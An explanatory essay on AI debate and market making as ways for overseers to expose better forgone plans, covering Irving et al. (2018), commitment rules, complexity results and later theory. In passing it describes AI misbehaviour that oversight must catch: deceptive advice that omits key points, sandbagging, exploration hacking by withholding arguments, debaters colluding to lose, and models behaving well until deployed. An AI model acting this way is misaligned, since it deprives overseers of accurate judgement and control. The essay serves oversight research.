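# Rival plans from opposing AI debaters as a way to expose better options

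## Why an overseer shown one plan cannot see what was given up

People who supervise AI systems mostly judge the output a system has produced. A plan can be free of mistakes and still be a poor choice, and this kind of supervision can miss that. To address this, some AI safety researchers have proposed adding a second AI that is rewarded for producing something better than the first one did, or for showing that something better existed. The idea grew out of work on AI debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human.

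Suppose a company that sells accounting software asks an AI for a plan to grow, and the AI proposes hiring salespeople in two new regions. The finance director spends a week checking the plan, finds that the budget and market figures are right, and expects it to bring in $7 million over three years. The board approves it. Nobody on the board knows that the company could have gained $15 million by selling its software through the banks its customers already use. The AI never mentioned this option. It may not have thought of it, or its training may have given it a reason to leave it out. The board cannot tell which, and in either case the company misses out on $8 million.

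BlueDot Impact's *Can we make AI systems safer by having them debate each other?*, an introduction for newcomers, uses a business growth strategy to explain the remedy, which is to ask two models for competing plans, let them argue over the merits of each, and pick the plan with the more compelling case. The judge in such a debate is the person or weaker AI model that decides between the proposals. The proposer is the AI that puts forward the first plan, and the challenger is the AI rewarded for beating it. The bank deal is a forgone alternative, meaning an available plan that the company gives up by adopting the proposed one. Regret is the value of the best available plan minus the value of the plan chosen, here 15 − 7 = 8 million dollars. Regret in this sense doesn't depend on how the board feels about its choice, and the board may be perfectly happy with it.

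### What checking a plan can find

Write v(p) for the value of a plan p, and A for the set of all plans the company could carry out. Then

regret(p) = max v(a) over all a in A, minus v(p).

The finance director spent the week checking only v(p), the last term. Even a perfect check would determine that term but not the maximum, because the bank deal isn't in the document. Finding the maximum requires searching outside the plan, and a judge who needed an AI to write the plan is poorly equipped to do that.

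In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) observe that a person who sees a single Go move from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, cannot judge its quality without being roughly as strong as AlphaZero. They make the same point about a suggested vacation destination. The Go move is legal and looks sensible, but a weaker player cannot tell whether a stronger one was available.

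An overseer can also miss the loss when looking at business results. In Vending-Bench 2, a test built by the company Andon Labs, an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a simulated year, and its score is the money it holds at the end. If an agent finishes with $10,000, an owner who checks the books will find that the orders arrived, the customers paid and there is money in the bank. But Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. The agent's $10,000 is poor by comparison, but the owner could not learn that from the books alone.

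A hostile AI could exploit an overseer who sees only one plan. *Unexploitable search*, a proposal from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, describes a researcher who asks an AI which experiments to run next. A deceptive AI could give "locally sound advice" that passes inspection every time while systematically leaving out the things the researcher has overlooked. One commenter objected that this is just sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and that comparing the advice with advice that mentions the overlooked issue would expose it, so long as people can recognise the issue once they see it. Another participant replied that, for some harmful omissions, it may be very hard to find an argument a human could follow. The commenter seems right about the comparison, but a second plan helps only if the judge can tell that it is better, which is a demanding condition.

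A judge can ask a broader question than "is anything here wrong?", and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) proposes something close to this. It outlines an argument that an AI research agent is safe to use, in which debaters contest questions such as whether a finished paper contains untrue claims. It concedes that a paper with true but subtly misleading claims, or with a suboptimal framing, might get through. The debaters would also contest whether each step along the way was the right next action, which comes nearer to asking about alternatives. But the judge would still need something to compare each action with, and one of the debaters would have to propose it.

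Human judges do not reliably consider the forgone alternative on their own. Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009), in *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, argue that consumers have to think of the alternatives a purchase would displace themselves, and often don't. In their best-known experiment, 75% of participants said they would buy a DVD for $14.99 when the other option was simply not to buy it. When the experimenters reworded that option to mention keeping the money for other purchases, the share fell to 55%. Participants already knew that money has other uses, so the reminder should not have affected their choices.

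The effect is real but smaller than that experiment suggests. Maguire, Persson and Tinghög (2023), in *Opportunity cost neglect*, pooled 39 experiments with 14,005 observations and found an average effect of 0.22 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect. The average drops to 0.16 without the original experiments. They also cite an argument that people under external constraints sometimes overrate what they are giving up. So these results are modest evidence that judges forget alternatives they could have thought of. The company's board has a worse problem, because a reminder that "other plans exist" would not have told the board about the banks.

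### Flawed, beaten or dominated

A challenger can attack a plan in several ways, and they differ in what they ask of the judge.

An opposing debater can critique the plan, which means claiming it has a flaw without offering an alternative. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that accompanied the paper, describes debate in roughly this way, with an AI pointing out flaws in a proposed action. Critiques are useful, but whether a plan has a flaw is nearly independent of whether a better plan exists. The sales plan had no flaw, yet it was worth $8 million less than the bank deal, and a plan with an obvious flaw may still be the best one anybody has.

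The challenger can instead claim that another plan is better overall by offering a counterproposal, a complete alternative plan that it commits to defending against the original. It can also make the stronger claim that the original is a dominated plan, meaning that some available alternative is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

In an invented example, a hospital has to replace its patient records system, and the proposer suggests that an outside contractor do it ward by ward. Scores run from 1 to 10 and higher is always better, so a 9 for cost means the plan is cheap.

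| Plan | Cost | Speed | Safety | Total, equal weights | Total, safety counted four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor, ward by ward (proposed) | 6 | 5 | 6 | 17 | 35 |
| Whole hospital in one weekend | 9 | 8 | 4 | 21 | 33 |
| Hospital's own staff, ward by ward | 7 | 5 | 8 | 20 | 44 |

The weekend switch scores three points higher than the contractor on cost and three higher on speed, but two lower on safety. If safety counts w times as much as each of the other criteria, the weekend plan leads by 6 − 2w points, so it is better only when w is below 3. Two sensible judges could therefore agree on every score in the table and still disagree about the plan if they weigh safety differently. A challenger who argues for the weekend plan has to persuade the judge of the trade-off as well as the scores.

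Using the hospital's own staff removes the trade-off. That plan matches the contractor on speed and beats it on cost and safety, so it wins however much weight the judge gives to safety. For the same reason, official British guidance treats dominance and trade-offs differently. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* tells analysts to tabulate the options and check for dominance before they ask decision makers about their preferences. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* lets analysts identify a dominating combination of choices directly, and uses the more elaborate method where there are complex technical trade-offs.

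A dominance claim rules out the dominated plan but does not show that the plan that beats it is the best one. The hospital should not hire the contractor, but with equal weights the weekend plan still outscores using the hospital's own staff, 21 to 20. The claim also depends on the list of criteria. If staff workload were added, the contractor would surely do better on it and would no longer be dominated. Real plans differ in many respects, so a challenger will usually find a rival that is better on balance long before it finds one that is at least as good on every criterion.

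### How much regret one rival reveals

Go back to the software company, and suppose a challenger answers the sales plan with a price rise for large customers, worth $9 million. The judge now knows that regret is at least 9 − 7 = 2 million. In general, for a proposed plan p and an available rival r,

regret(p) ≥ v(r) − v(p),

because the best available plan is worth at least as much as r. This is a lower bound only. The bank deal, at $15 million, is still missing, and the true regret of the sales plan is 8. If the board switches to the price rise it has made a real gain of 2 million and still carries a regret of 6, with nothing in either plan to warn it.

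More rival plans can raise the lower bound on regret but can never establish an upper bound. Ten further counterproposals worth $8 million each would leave the lower bound unchanged. An upper bound requires an argument about every possible plan. If the company could show, for example, that no strategy in its market could earn more than $16 million, then the regret of the sales plan could not exceed $9 million.

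The bound also assumes that the judge values the plans correctly. Competition between plans doesn't help a judge who can be persuaded to choose the worse one. Suppose the price rise is really worth $6 million and the challenger convinced the judge it was worth $9 million. The judge believes that switching gained $2 million, but the company actually lost $1 million, and its regret rose from $8 million to $9 million.

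### Training two AIs against each other

The judge can also get less direct evidence that no better plan is missing. If a capable challenger had every incentive to find a better plan and failed, the judge has some reason to think none exists. How strong that reason is depends on how the two AIs were trained.

Irving and his co-authors set up debate as a zero-sum game in which the judge picks one winner and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of being picked. A challenger therefore gains nothing by agreeing with the proposer's plan. BlueDot Impact warns that models which share a goal outside the game could still collude despite this scoring, with one agreeing to lose on purpose.

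An equilibrium is a pair of policies, one for each player, where neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. Suppose both AIs know of all three growth plans, and the judge always ranks two plans correctly. A proposer that names the sales plan loses to a challenger that names the price rise or the bank deal. A proposer that names the price rise loses to a challenger that names the bank deal. Only the bank deal can't be beaten, so the proposer names it at equilibrium, and the company's regret is zero. The board only had to recognise the better of two plans when it saw them, even if it hadn't known about the banks beforehand.

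If neither AI considers the bank deal, the same reasoning stops at the price rise. Neither can then do better by switching to another plan it considers, and the company is still 6 million short.

Self-play is the usual method for getting near an equilibrium. A model plays against copies of itself, and training strengthens whatever won. Irving and colleagues point out that the difficulty rises naturally, because each debater starts against an opponent that plays at random and has to keep up as that opponent improves. Self-play produced programs that beat the best human players at Go, but OpenAI said in 2018 that it had no theoretical guarantee that self-play would reach optimal play in debate.

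Training can also stall because of exploration hacking, a more worrying problem in which a model avoids trying some strategies that would have earned a high reward, so training never strengthens them. Buhl and colleagues give the example of debaters withholding good counterarguments from humans. A bank deal that both AIs avoid would be another example. As one test, they suggest freezing one debater while continuing to train its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the opponent had no strong replies left to discover. They wrote in 2025 that they did not know how to get robust guarantees of this kind, and called this a major gap in their argument.

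This is part of scalable oversight, the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback when human judges have limited time and skill. Most proposed methods, including debate, use AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading lab using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production.

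Whether a challenger would have helped the software company depends on two questions. The first is whether competition brings out the best option, or only the option that the judge can easily compare with the one already proposed. The second is how a binding counterproposal, which the challenger must keep defending once it has proposed it, differs from market making, where one AI predicts the judge's final answer and another is rewarded for changing that prediction.

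## The 2018 debate proposal: one AI names a plan, the other names a better one

A vacation example in the 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues uses a second AI to expose a forgone alternative. Someone asks two AIs, Alice (the proposer) and Bob (the challenger), where to go on vacation. Each AI states an answer, and then they take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, before a judge picks a winner.

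### Alaska, Bali and the passport

Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob would win if the debate stopped there. Alice then points out something the judge hasn't thought of, that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and this puts her ahead. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which makes Bali possible again.

Bob first makes a counterproposal, Alice criticizes it with her point about the passport, and Bob answers her criticism in his last move. The judge may feel certain after each of these moves and be wrong each time, first because they didn't remember the passport and then because they didn't know about the expedited service. The debate ends when one AI resigns because it no longer believes another statement would change the judge's mind, so it can continue even after the judge feels certain.

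Strong players wouldn't produce this exchange, because an Alice that foresaw all of it would not open with Alaska, and training is supposed to produce that foresight. In an online discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues, a commenter asked why Alice would bring up the passport knowing that Bob had a good answer. Irving called the example "overly simple" and suggested thinking through debates of two to four steps with more realistic counterarguments.

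### Why Hawaii has to lose

Suppose Alice had answered Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!" instead of raising the passport problem. Irving and colleagues say that Bob should then win, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska. An AI that switches to a new argument has admitted defeat. This commitment rule requires a debater to keep defending the plan it named.

The rule against switching keeps debates short. The full case for a destination is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows a single path through it. If Alice could switch to Hawaii, Bob would have to beat Hawaii, then Fiji, then whatever came next. The judge would again have to compare every destination with every other, and Alice could put off losing as long as it could name another destination. Splitting the vacation between Alaska and Bali would also count as a switch, although competitive policy debaters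 often answer a rival plan by combining it with their own.

But sometimes Hawaii is the best option. Say that Hawaii is worth 9 to the traveller, Bali 7 and Alaska 5. Bob wins with Bali, the traveller goes there, and regret is 9 − 7 = 2, even though Alice named Hawaii. Bob had no reason to mention Hawaii, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska. The rule also gives Alice a bad incentive, because once it has opened with Alaska, its best chance of winning is to keep quiet about Hawaii and attack Bali.

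Irving and colleagues accept that this would be unnatural in a human discussion, where people learn from each other as they go, but they care about the equilibrium that training reaches. After repeatedly losing with Alaska, Alice should learn to open with Hawaii, and then nobody needs to switch. The 2 points are lost in a practice game that no traveller acts on. But someone using a debate to make one real decision would do better to award Bob the win and then start a new debate with Hawaii as the opening plan.

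The same commenter asked what happens to a debater that honestly changes its mind after more thought. Under the commitment rule it loses, just like a debater caught defending a bad plan. Irving and colleagues discuss a more lenient variant that uses a new pair of agents at each step and rewards each agent only for its own statement. A later agent then has no incentive to defend an earlier agent's mistake. But the judge must decide whether a single statement in the middle of a debate was good, which is harder than judging who won the debate, just as an amateur can see who won a game of Go but usually can't say which move lost it.

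### Proving the two-round result

Irving and colleagues claim that if the judge can rank any two destinations, perfect play in a two-statement debate finds the best destination. The proof generalizes the reasoning about the software company's three growth plans.

One AI, Alice, names a plan. The other, Bob, hears it and then names a plan of his own. Alice wins if the judge ranks her plan at least as high as Bob's.

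- If x is not the best destination, some y ranks above it. Bob names that y, H(x, y) = 0, and Alice loses.
- If x is the best destination, nothing ranks above it. H(x, y) = 1 for every y, and Alice wins whatever Bob names.

So Alice can be sure of winning only by opening with the best destination. The winning condition is

∃x ∀y H(x, y) = 1,

which reads "there is an x such that for all y, the judge ranks x at least as high as y". Alice wins ties, so if two destinations are equally good it may open with either.

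This saves the judge a lot of work. If a trip involves 30 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to fly and whether to rent a car, there are 2³⁰ possible trips, a little over a billion. A judge who compared them one pair at a time, keeping the better trip each time, would need about a billion comparisons. In the debate, the AIs search through the possible trips, and the judge makes only one comparison, between the two trips they name.

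Irving and colleagues place the two-round game in a table of complexity classes, which are sets of yes-or-no questions grouped by how hard they are to answer. They replace the human judge with a computer program H whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. In the table below, q is the question, and the last column applies each row to the vacation example.

| Statements by AIs | Formula | Class | Machine learning counterpart | Vacation |
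|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | Supervised learning | The judge chooses unaided |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning | One AI names a destination and the judge checks it |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Two-round games | A second AI names a rival |
| n, fixed | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, …) | ΣₙP | n-round games | The AIs also argue about passports |
| Grows with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, …) | PSPACE | Variable-round games | The argument runs as long as it needs to |

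The row with one AI isn't enough for the vacation question. *Downward self-reducibility in the total function polynomial hierarchy* (2025) explains why using ordered lists, where verifying that an item comes first means checking a statement about all the other items. PSPACE, in the bottom row, contains every question that a program can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues prove that debate with perfect players can answer all of these questions, but they call these results analogies and don't expect real machine learning systems to do the same.

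A judge with a consistent ranking always has a top choice, so the answer to "is there a best destination?" is always yes, and the useful output is the destination itself. A proper yes-or-no question would be "is the best destination in the United States?" One AI would name an American destination, the other a foreign one, and the better-ranked destination would win. *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Linear Ordering Principle* (Hirsch and Volkovich, 2025) studies a class built on games of this kind, in which two provers each name a point in an ordering that a fast program can check. That class lies inside Σ₂P, so a judge with a consistent ranking may need less than the full power of the two-round row.

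### What the proof assumes

The proof requires that the judge can rank every pair of destinations and that the rankings are never circular. It also requires that Bob can find the better destination, just as the software company's challenger had to think of the bank deal.

Rankings that run in a circle are a realistic problem when the judge is a group. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges to deal with individual bias, but a majority can go in circles even when every member is perfectly consistent. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, use this old paradox to compare ways of training language models. Applied to the vacation, with invented shares, it looks like this:

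| Share of judges | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Alaska | Bali | Hawaii |
| 25% | Bali | Hawaii | Alaska |
| 35% | Hawaii | Alaska | Bali |

Alaska beats Bali by 75 to 25, Bali beats Hawaii by 65 to 35, and Hawaii beats Alaska by 60 to 40. Since each destination loses to one of the others, there is no best one for the debate to find, and Bob can win the vote whichever one Alice names first.

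If one judge drawn at random decides instead, Alice can choose the plan that wins most often against Bob's best reply. Alice would win 40% of the time with Alaska, 35% with Hawaii and 25% with Bali, so it opens with Alaska. Pásztor and colleagues call this kind of choice the least exploitable action. It's a sensible way to settle the game, but it shows only that the majority against Alaska is smaller than the majorities against Hawaii and Bali.

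### When the judge undervalues the best plan

A judge's ranking can also be complete and consistent but wrong. Argument is supposed to correct it, but may do so only partly.

Suppose the true values are still 5, 7 and 9, each AI gets three statements to support its destination, and each true, relevant fact raises the judge's score by one point. Alaska has no favourable facts that the judge doesn't already know, Bali has three and Hawaii has six.

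| Destination | Judge's first impression | After three statements | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bali | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Hawaii | 3 | 6 | 9 |

With no argument, the judge would choose Alaska, for a regret of 4. After argument, the judge prefers Bali, which lowers the regret to 2. Debate can't lower it further, because Bali beats Hawaii by 7 to 6 if Alice opens with Hawaii, and no plan beats Bali. Training rewards whichever plan wins, so play settles on Bali, and more training only makes that result more reliable, even if both AIs know that Hawaii is better.

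Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, include this in their general model of debate. They treat the choice of opening answers as a zero-sum game whose payoffs depend on how the later argument would go, and propose measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. In a simplified version, the debaters can only reveal true facts, one at a time, to a judge with limited patience. If the right answer depends on at most N facts and each debater may reveal N of them, either debater can show the judge everything relevant, and the right answer wins. In the vacation example, five statements each would be enough, because Hawaii would then beat Bali 8 to 7.

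Hawaii loses because its case takes longer to make, so competition here brings out the plan that is easiest to compare instead of the best one. The commenter in the discussion with Irving and colleagues made the same objection using software. If debaters have room only for short arguments, they can't explain why a program has a good design, so they will write programs that win on size and speed instead. Irving agreed that this bias exists but said that one could also call it a bias "towards answers that we can be confident of". Bali in the table fits that description, but the traveller still misses the better option, Hawaii.

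Longer debates help only if the judge responds to what the AIs say. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. A judge who has made up their mind about Hawaii might not change it, whatever the AIs say.

### Plans that are too different to compare

Some judges won't be able to rank Alaska against Bali, because glaciers and beaches are too different. Irving and colleagues therefore let a debater argue that nobody can answer the question with confidence. The judge should reward Alice for making that case successfully. To defeat it, Bob has to show an advantage of Bali that isn't offset by an advantage of Alaska the judge can't compare with it.

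The 2018 proposal illustrates the idea with a long board game and a debate of only 100 moves. Alice says that the game can't be settled in 100 moves. The two AIs then play, with Bob trying to win within that limit and Alice trying to delay him. If Bob succeeds, the question was answerable in a debate of that length, but if he fails, Alice has shown that it wasn't.

Bob's task in the vacation case is hard because it comes close to showing that Bali dominates Alaska. In the hospital example, a proposer defending the contractor could plead ignorance against the weekend switch, which was less safe, but not against the plan to use the hospital's own staff, which dominated the contractor.

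If the judge accepts every such plea, the two-round result becomes much weaker. An opening plan is then safe if no rival dominates it, and many plans may meet that standard. The hospital's proposer could safely open with either the weekend switch or the hospital's own staff, and the rules of the game would not favor the better one. Picking the wrong one loses one point with equal weights, but 11 points if safety counts four times as much. The challenger would also have a reason to look for rivals that closely resemble the opening plan, since those are the easiest to show as better. Laboratory studies of how people choose between options suggest that this incentive is real.

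Irving and colleagues also warn that debate would be useless if the best strategy were always to argue that nobody can know anything. They point out that overseers could notice if Alice always said the answer can't be known, but might not notice questions on which she should have said this and Bob couldn't win by saying so.

### A test of commitment with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues ran one experiment in the 2018 paper, and its clearest result concerns commitment. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Two debaters could see the whole image, but the judge, a small image classifier, could not. The debaters took turns revealing one pixel at a time, up to a total of four or six, and couldn't lie about what a pixel showed. One debater had to be honest, and the other had to argue for a wrong digit.

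The game had two sets of rules. With commitment, the liar had to name its false digit at the start, and the judge compared only the two digits claimed. Without commitment, the liar won if the judge guessed any wrong digit.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins without commitment | Honest wins with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

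Commitment cut the honest debater's losses by more than half, from 40.3% to 14.8% with four pixels and from 25.6% to 11.1% with six, even though the scoring favored the liar. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie worked.

If an image shows a 4 and the liar has committed to 9, the honest debater can use all its pixels to distinguish a 4 from a 9. Without that commitment, the honest debater would have to choose pixels that rule out 9, 7, 1 and every other digit at once. Bob benefits in the same way when Alice has to stick with Alaska.

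The lies that still worked were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because debaters could reveal only bright pixels. An honest debater could have disproved an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 needs a stroke, but the rules didn't allow it. Even a small limit on what debaters can show the judge can make particular errors harder to expose.

The experiment measures the benefits of commitment but not its drawbacks. Each image has one right answer, and the honest debater has it from the start, so neither debater ever names a better answer partway through. The debaters also used a search algorithm with direct access to the judge, which approximates very strong play but doesn't test whether training would produce it.

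Commitment is harder to enforce in ordinary language. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in late 2019 in which people debated tricky physics questions. Dishonest debaters often dodged questions, and when an opponent pinned down a claim, they said they had meant something else. The researchers responded with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know how the argument has developed since, so a dishonest debater must either fix all its details in advance, which exposes the flaw, or risk contradicting itself. The researchers reported that cross-examination seemed to help.

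This matters more for plans than for digits. "Bali" is fairly clear, but "a phased expansion into new regions" could mean many things, and a debater that can keep reinterpreting its plan hasn't really committed to it.

### One debate per action, and none after training

In many plans, later steps depend on how earlier ones turned out. A travel agent AI, for example, can't choose a hotel until it knows which flight it got. Irving and colleagues say that training such a system requires one debate per action. The AIs would debate the flight, the system would book it, and then they would debate the hotel. The judge in each debate has to evaluate an action by its consequences, because the cheapest flight may land in a town with no hotel rooms left.

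Under the 2018 proposal, the system can stop after the AIs give their opening answers once training is complete. The argument that follows those answers in training is meant to teach Alice which ones hold up against objections. Once she has learned to open with the best plan, Bob cannot name a better one, and both may give the same answer.

In the online discussion, Irving raised the problem that the AIs might be drawn towards giving the same answer even when it is slightly wrong. In the example of the judge with three statements per side, if both AIs say Bali, neither gains by switching to Hawaii, and an overseer sees two strong AIs in complete agreement.

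This also means the person using the trained system sees only one plan, with no rival. The software company's board would again have a single growth strategy to consider. It would have more reason to trust that strategy, but only because of how the system was trained. Buhl and colleagues are less willing to rely on the initial training alone. In their safety argument, debate and retraining continue during deployment, because a model might stop playing its best strategy when it meets new situations.

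There is also some evidence that the reply is worth keeping, because it can be the better answer when training is imperfect. In the training method of Pásztor and colleagues, a model called the Leader commits to a response, and a model called the Follower sees it and tries to produce one that people would prefer. The Follower's responses consistently beat those of models trained by two established methods, while the Leader's were about as good as those from one of these methods. These were small language models compared on general preferences, so the result may not carry over to long plans.

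### Later theory of proposers and critics

Researchers have since given the two AIs more distinct jobs. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), one AI, Alice, breaks a claim into smaller claims and defends them. The other, Bob, can pick one of these to examine further, or object that the whole argument is too sensitive to small errors.

Their example is a claim that holds if most papers in a field support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, Alice must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob checks papers at random from her two thirds, each has at least a (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4 chance of being misreported. But if Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error would overturn it, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Bob can object to so narrow a margin, and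 Alice then loses.

Li and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy for both AIs in this game, meaning each one's best choice whatever the other does. An earlier protocol guaranteed only that Bob had some winning response to each dishonest strategy of Alice's, and that response could depend on her strategy in complicated ways. Li and colleagues argue that the stronger guarantee should make training more stable. The vacation game has the same property if the judge ranks every pair correctly, since naming the best destination is then the safest choice for both Alice and Bob.

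Bob is only a critic in this protocol, though, so it is poorly suited to finding a forgone alternative. Take the claim that Bali is at least as good as each of 1,000 other destinations, which a single exception would make false. Alice could answer Bob's objection by repeatedly splitting the list in half, so that each step contains only two smaller claims. Bob could simply name Hawaii if it already had it in mind, but otherwise it would have to guess which half contains the exception ten times in a row, with about a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The protocol reduces the work of checking, but somebody still has to search for the better plan.

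*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that adding a critic helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims.

All of these proofs describe what perfect players would do against a known judge. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) ask whether AIs that don't initially know how the judge decides can learn to give right answers. They find that the choice of reward matters a great deal.

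In one example, a proposer repeatedly answers the same yes-or-no question, supporting its answer with one of two arguments. If it uses the good argument, the judge always rules for the truth. If it uses the bad one, the judge adopts whatever the responder says. Suppose the responder wants to minimise its worst-case losses. In the worst case, the proposer is right every time and the responder loses every round whatever it does, so it may as well always agree. There is a one in four chance that the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument. The responder then agrees, so the proposer wins and keeps repeating the mistake forever.

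The fix is to count only the losses that the responder could have avoided. Lechner and colleagues also call this regret, but they mean lost debates, not the value of a forgone plan. A responder that minimises it always objects, and the expected total number of wrong answers falls to at most 1.5, however long the game lasts. The failure depends on the responder planning for the worst case, and ordinary training on average results would probably teach it to object. Even so, when the proposer is usually right, there is a real risk that the challenger gains nothing from trying.

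Opposition between debaters can also cause mistakes. In another example, rival debaters are wrong in half the rounds in the worst case, even with the improved reward, while debaters that cooperate make at most one mistake. Errors by the judge also do more damage in training than in a single debate. In some problems where debaters would make d mistakes while learning from a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts raise the total in proportion to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answers afterwards, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes over the long run.

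## Market making: one AI predicts the judge's choice, the other tries to change it

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed market making as a variation on debate in *AI safety via market making* (2020). One AI model, the predictor, forecasts what the judge will think at the end of a discussion. Training rewards a second model, the adversary, for saying things that change the forecast. The adversary can attack plan A, bring up plan C, and then attack plan C, because it doesn't have to name one rival plan and stand by it as the challenger does in the 2018 debates.

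### Training on a yes-or-no question

Suppose a town council asks whether it should rebuild a worn-out bridge on the same site. Hubinger's training procedure goes like this:

1. The predictor reads the question and everything the adversary has said so far, which at first is nothing. It outputs the probability that the judge will end up answering yes.
2. The adversary reads the same material and can also put questions to the predictor. It then writes a statement meant to push the next forecast as far as possible from the current one.
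3. The statement goes into the transcript, and the two AIs return to step 1. They stop when the forecast stops changing, or after a set number of rounds.
4. The judge, a human in Hubinger's version, reads the whole transcript and gives a final probability for yes.
5. The training program scores both AIs on every round.

Each score is a loss, a number that training tries to minimize. The predictor's loss for a round is small if its forecast was close to the judge's final probability. The adversary's loss is small if the next forecast is far from the current one, in either direction. No forecast follows the last statement, so the judge's final probability can be used instead, or the predictor can make one extra forecast.

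Suppose the predictor's forecasts are 70%, 25% and 60%, and the judge, who answers only once, after reading everything, gives 62%. The forecasts missed by 8, 37 and 2 points, so training corrects the second one the most. The adversary's first statement moved the forecast by 45 points and its second by 35, so the first did slightly better. These shifts were in one AI's guess about the judge, and no human changed their mind.

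The name comes from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay $1 if some event happens. A price of 70 cents for a "yes" share implies a 70% chance. Now imagine a trader who can influence the event. If this trader has $1 and a way to cut the chance to 25%, they should buy "no" shares at 30 cents. They get 3.33 shares, each worth 75 cents on average, for a total of $2.50. In general, a trader who buys at price p and moves the chance to q expects to gain

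q/p − 1 per dollar on "yes" shares, or (1 − q)/(1 − p) − 1 per dollar on "no" shares.

The further q is from p, the more the trader makes. If a trader like this finds nothing worth doing at the current price, the price must already account for everything the trader could do.

Hubinger replaces the event with the judge's final opinion, and the trader's actions with arguments. If no argument can change the forecast, it is an estimate of what the judge would believe after hearing all the arguments, including ones nobody has made yet. Hubinger calls this a sort of reflective equilibrium, a view that further reflection would not change.

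### Open questions, and an illustration with three plans

A yes-or-no forecast is of limited use to someone who wants a plan, so for open questions the predictor gives a probability to every text the judge might write as a final answer. Language models can already do this. The rounds run as before. The predictor's loss is small if it gave a high probability to the answer the judge wrote, and the adversary does well if its statement makes the earlier forecast look poor.

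Suppose the council is considering whether to rebuild its bridge on the same site (plan A) or repair it again (plan B). The table gives the predictor's forecast of the judge's choice, using invented numbers.

| Round | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | What the adversary says next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% | Plan C is to build upstream, so that traffic can use the old bridge until the new one opens |
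| 2 | 25% | 5% | 70% | The land upstream floods every spring and would cut off the approach road |
| 3 | 65% | 15% | 20% | Nothing it can say would move the forecast further |

The judge reads both statements and chooses plan A. The predictor did worst in the second round, when it gave A only a 25% chance. The adversary was rewarded for lowering A's chances by 45 points and then for raising them by 40, so it gained almost as much from discrediting plan C as from proposing it. A debater bound by the commitment rule would have had to defend plan C despite the floods, and would probably have lost.

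After many questions like this, the predictor should learn to discount plans that are attractive only at first. It might start by giving plan A 65% before anyone mentions plan C, so the adversary would gain little by bringing up plan C. If the land upstream were dry, the same training should teach the predictor to start with plan C, even though the council had asked only about A and B. Market making can thus reveal a forgone alternative by making it the predicted answer.

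### Why the adversary must care only about its next step

Hubinger requires both AIs to be myopic, meaning that each tries to do well on the current round and ignores the rounds after it.

He explains the danger with Katja Grace's older idea of getting the truth out of a liar by paying them whenever their information changes your mind. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 debate paper, concluded that this wouldn't work because a liar who plans ahead would split what they know into tiny pieces and collect a payment for each. An adversary that plans ahead could hold back information in the same way, and the transcript might end with most of it unsaid. A myopic adversary has no reason to save anything for later, so it should state at once everything that pushes in its chosen direction.

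The predictor can also go wrong by planning, because its forecast can affect the judge's choice. For example, the judge might lean towards plan A after hearing that the predictor expects them to choose it. The predictor might then learn to make forecasts that come true because it made them. Hubinger wants it to predict the judge without trying to steer them.

Hubinger sees the requirement as an advantage over debate. Debaters must not plan across debates, because one that did might behave well throughout training to get deployed and then do something else. But they have to plan within a debate, as Alice does when it foresees the argument about the passport, so anyone inspecting a debater has to work out how far ahead it is planning. In market making, any planning beyond the current round is a warning sign, which Hubinger expects to be considerably easier to detect. He proposes checking for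 it with tools that examine a model's internal workings, and with the predictor as an assistant to the human overseers. He acknowledged in 2020 that whether this would work was an open question.

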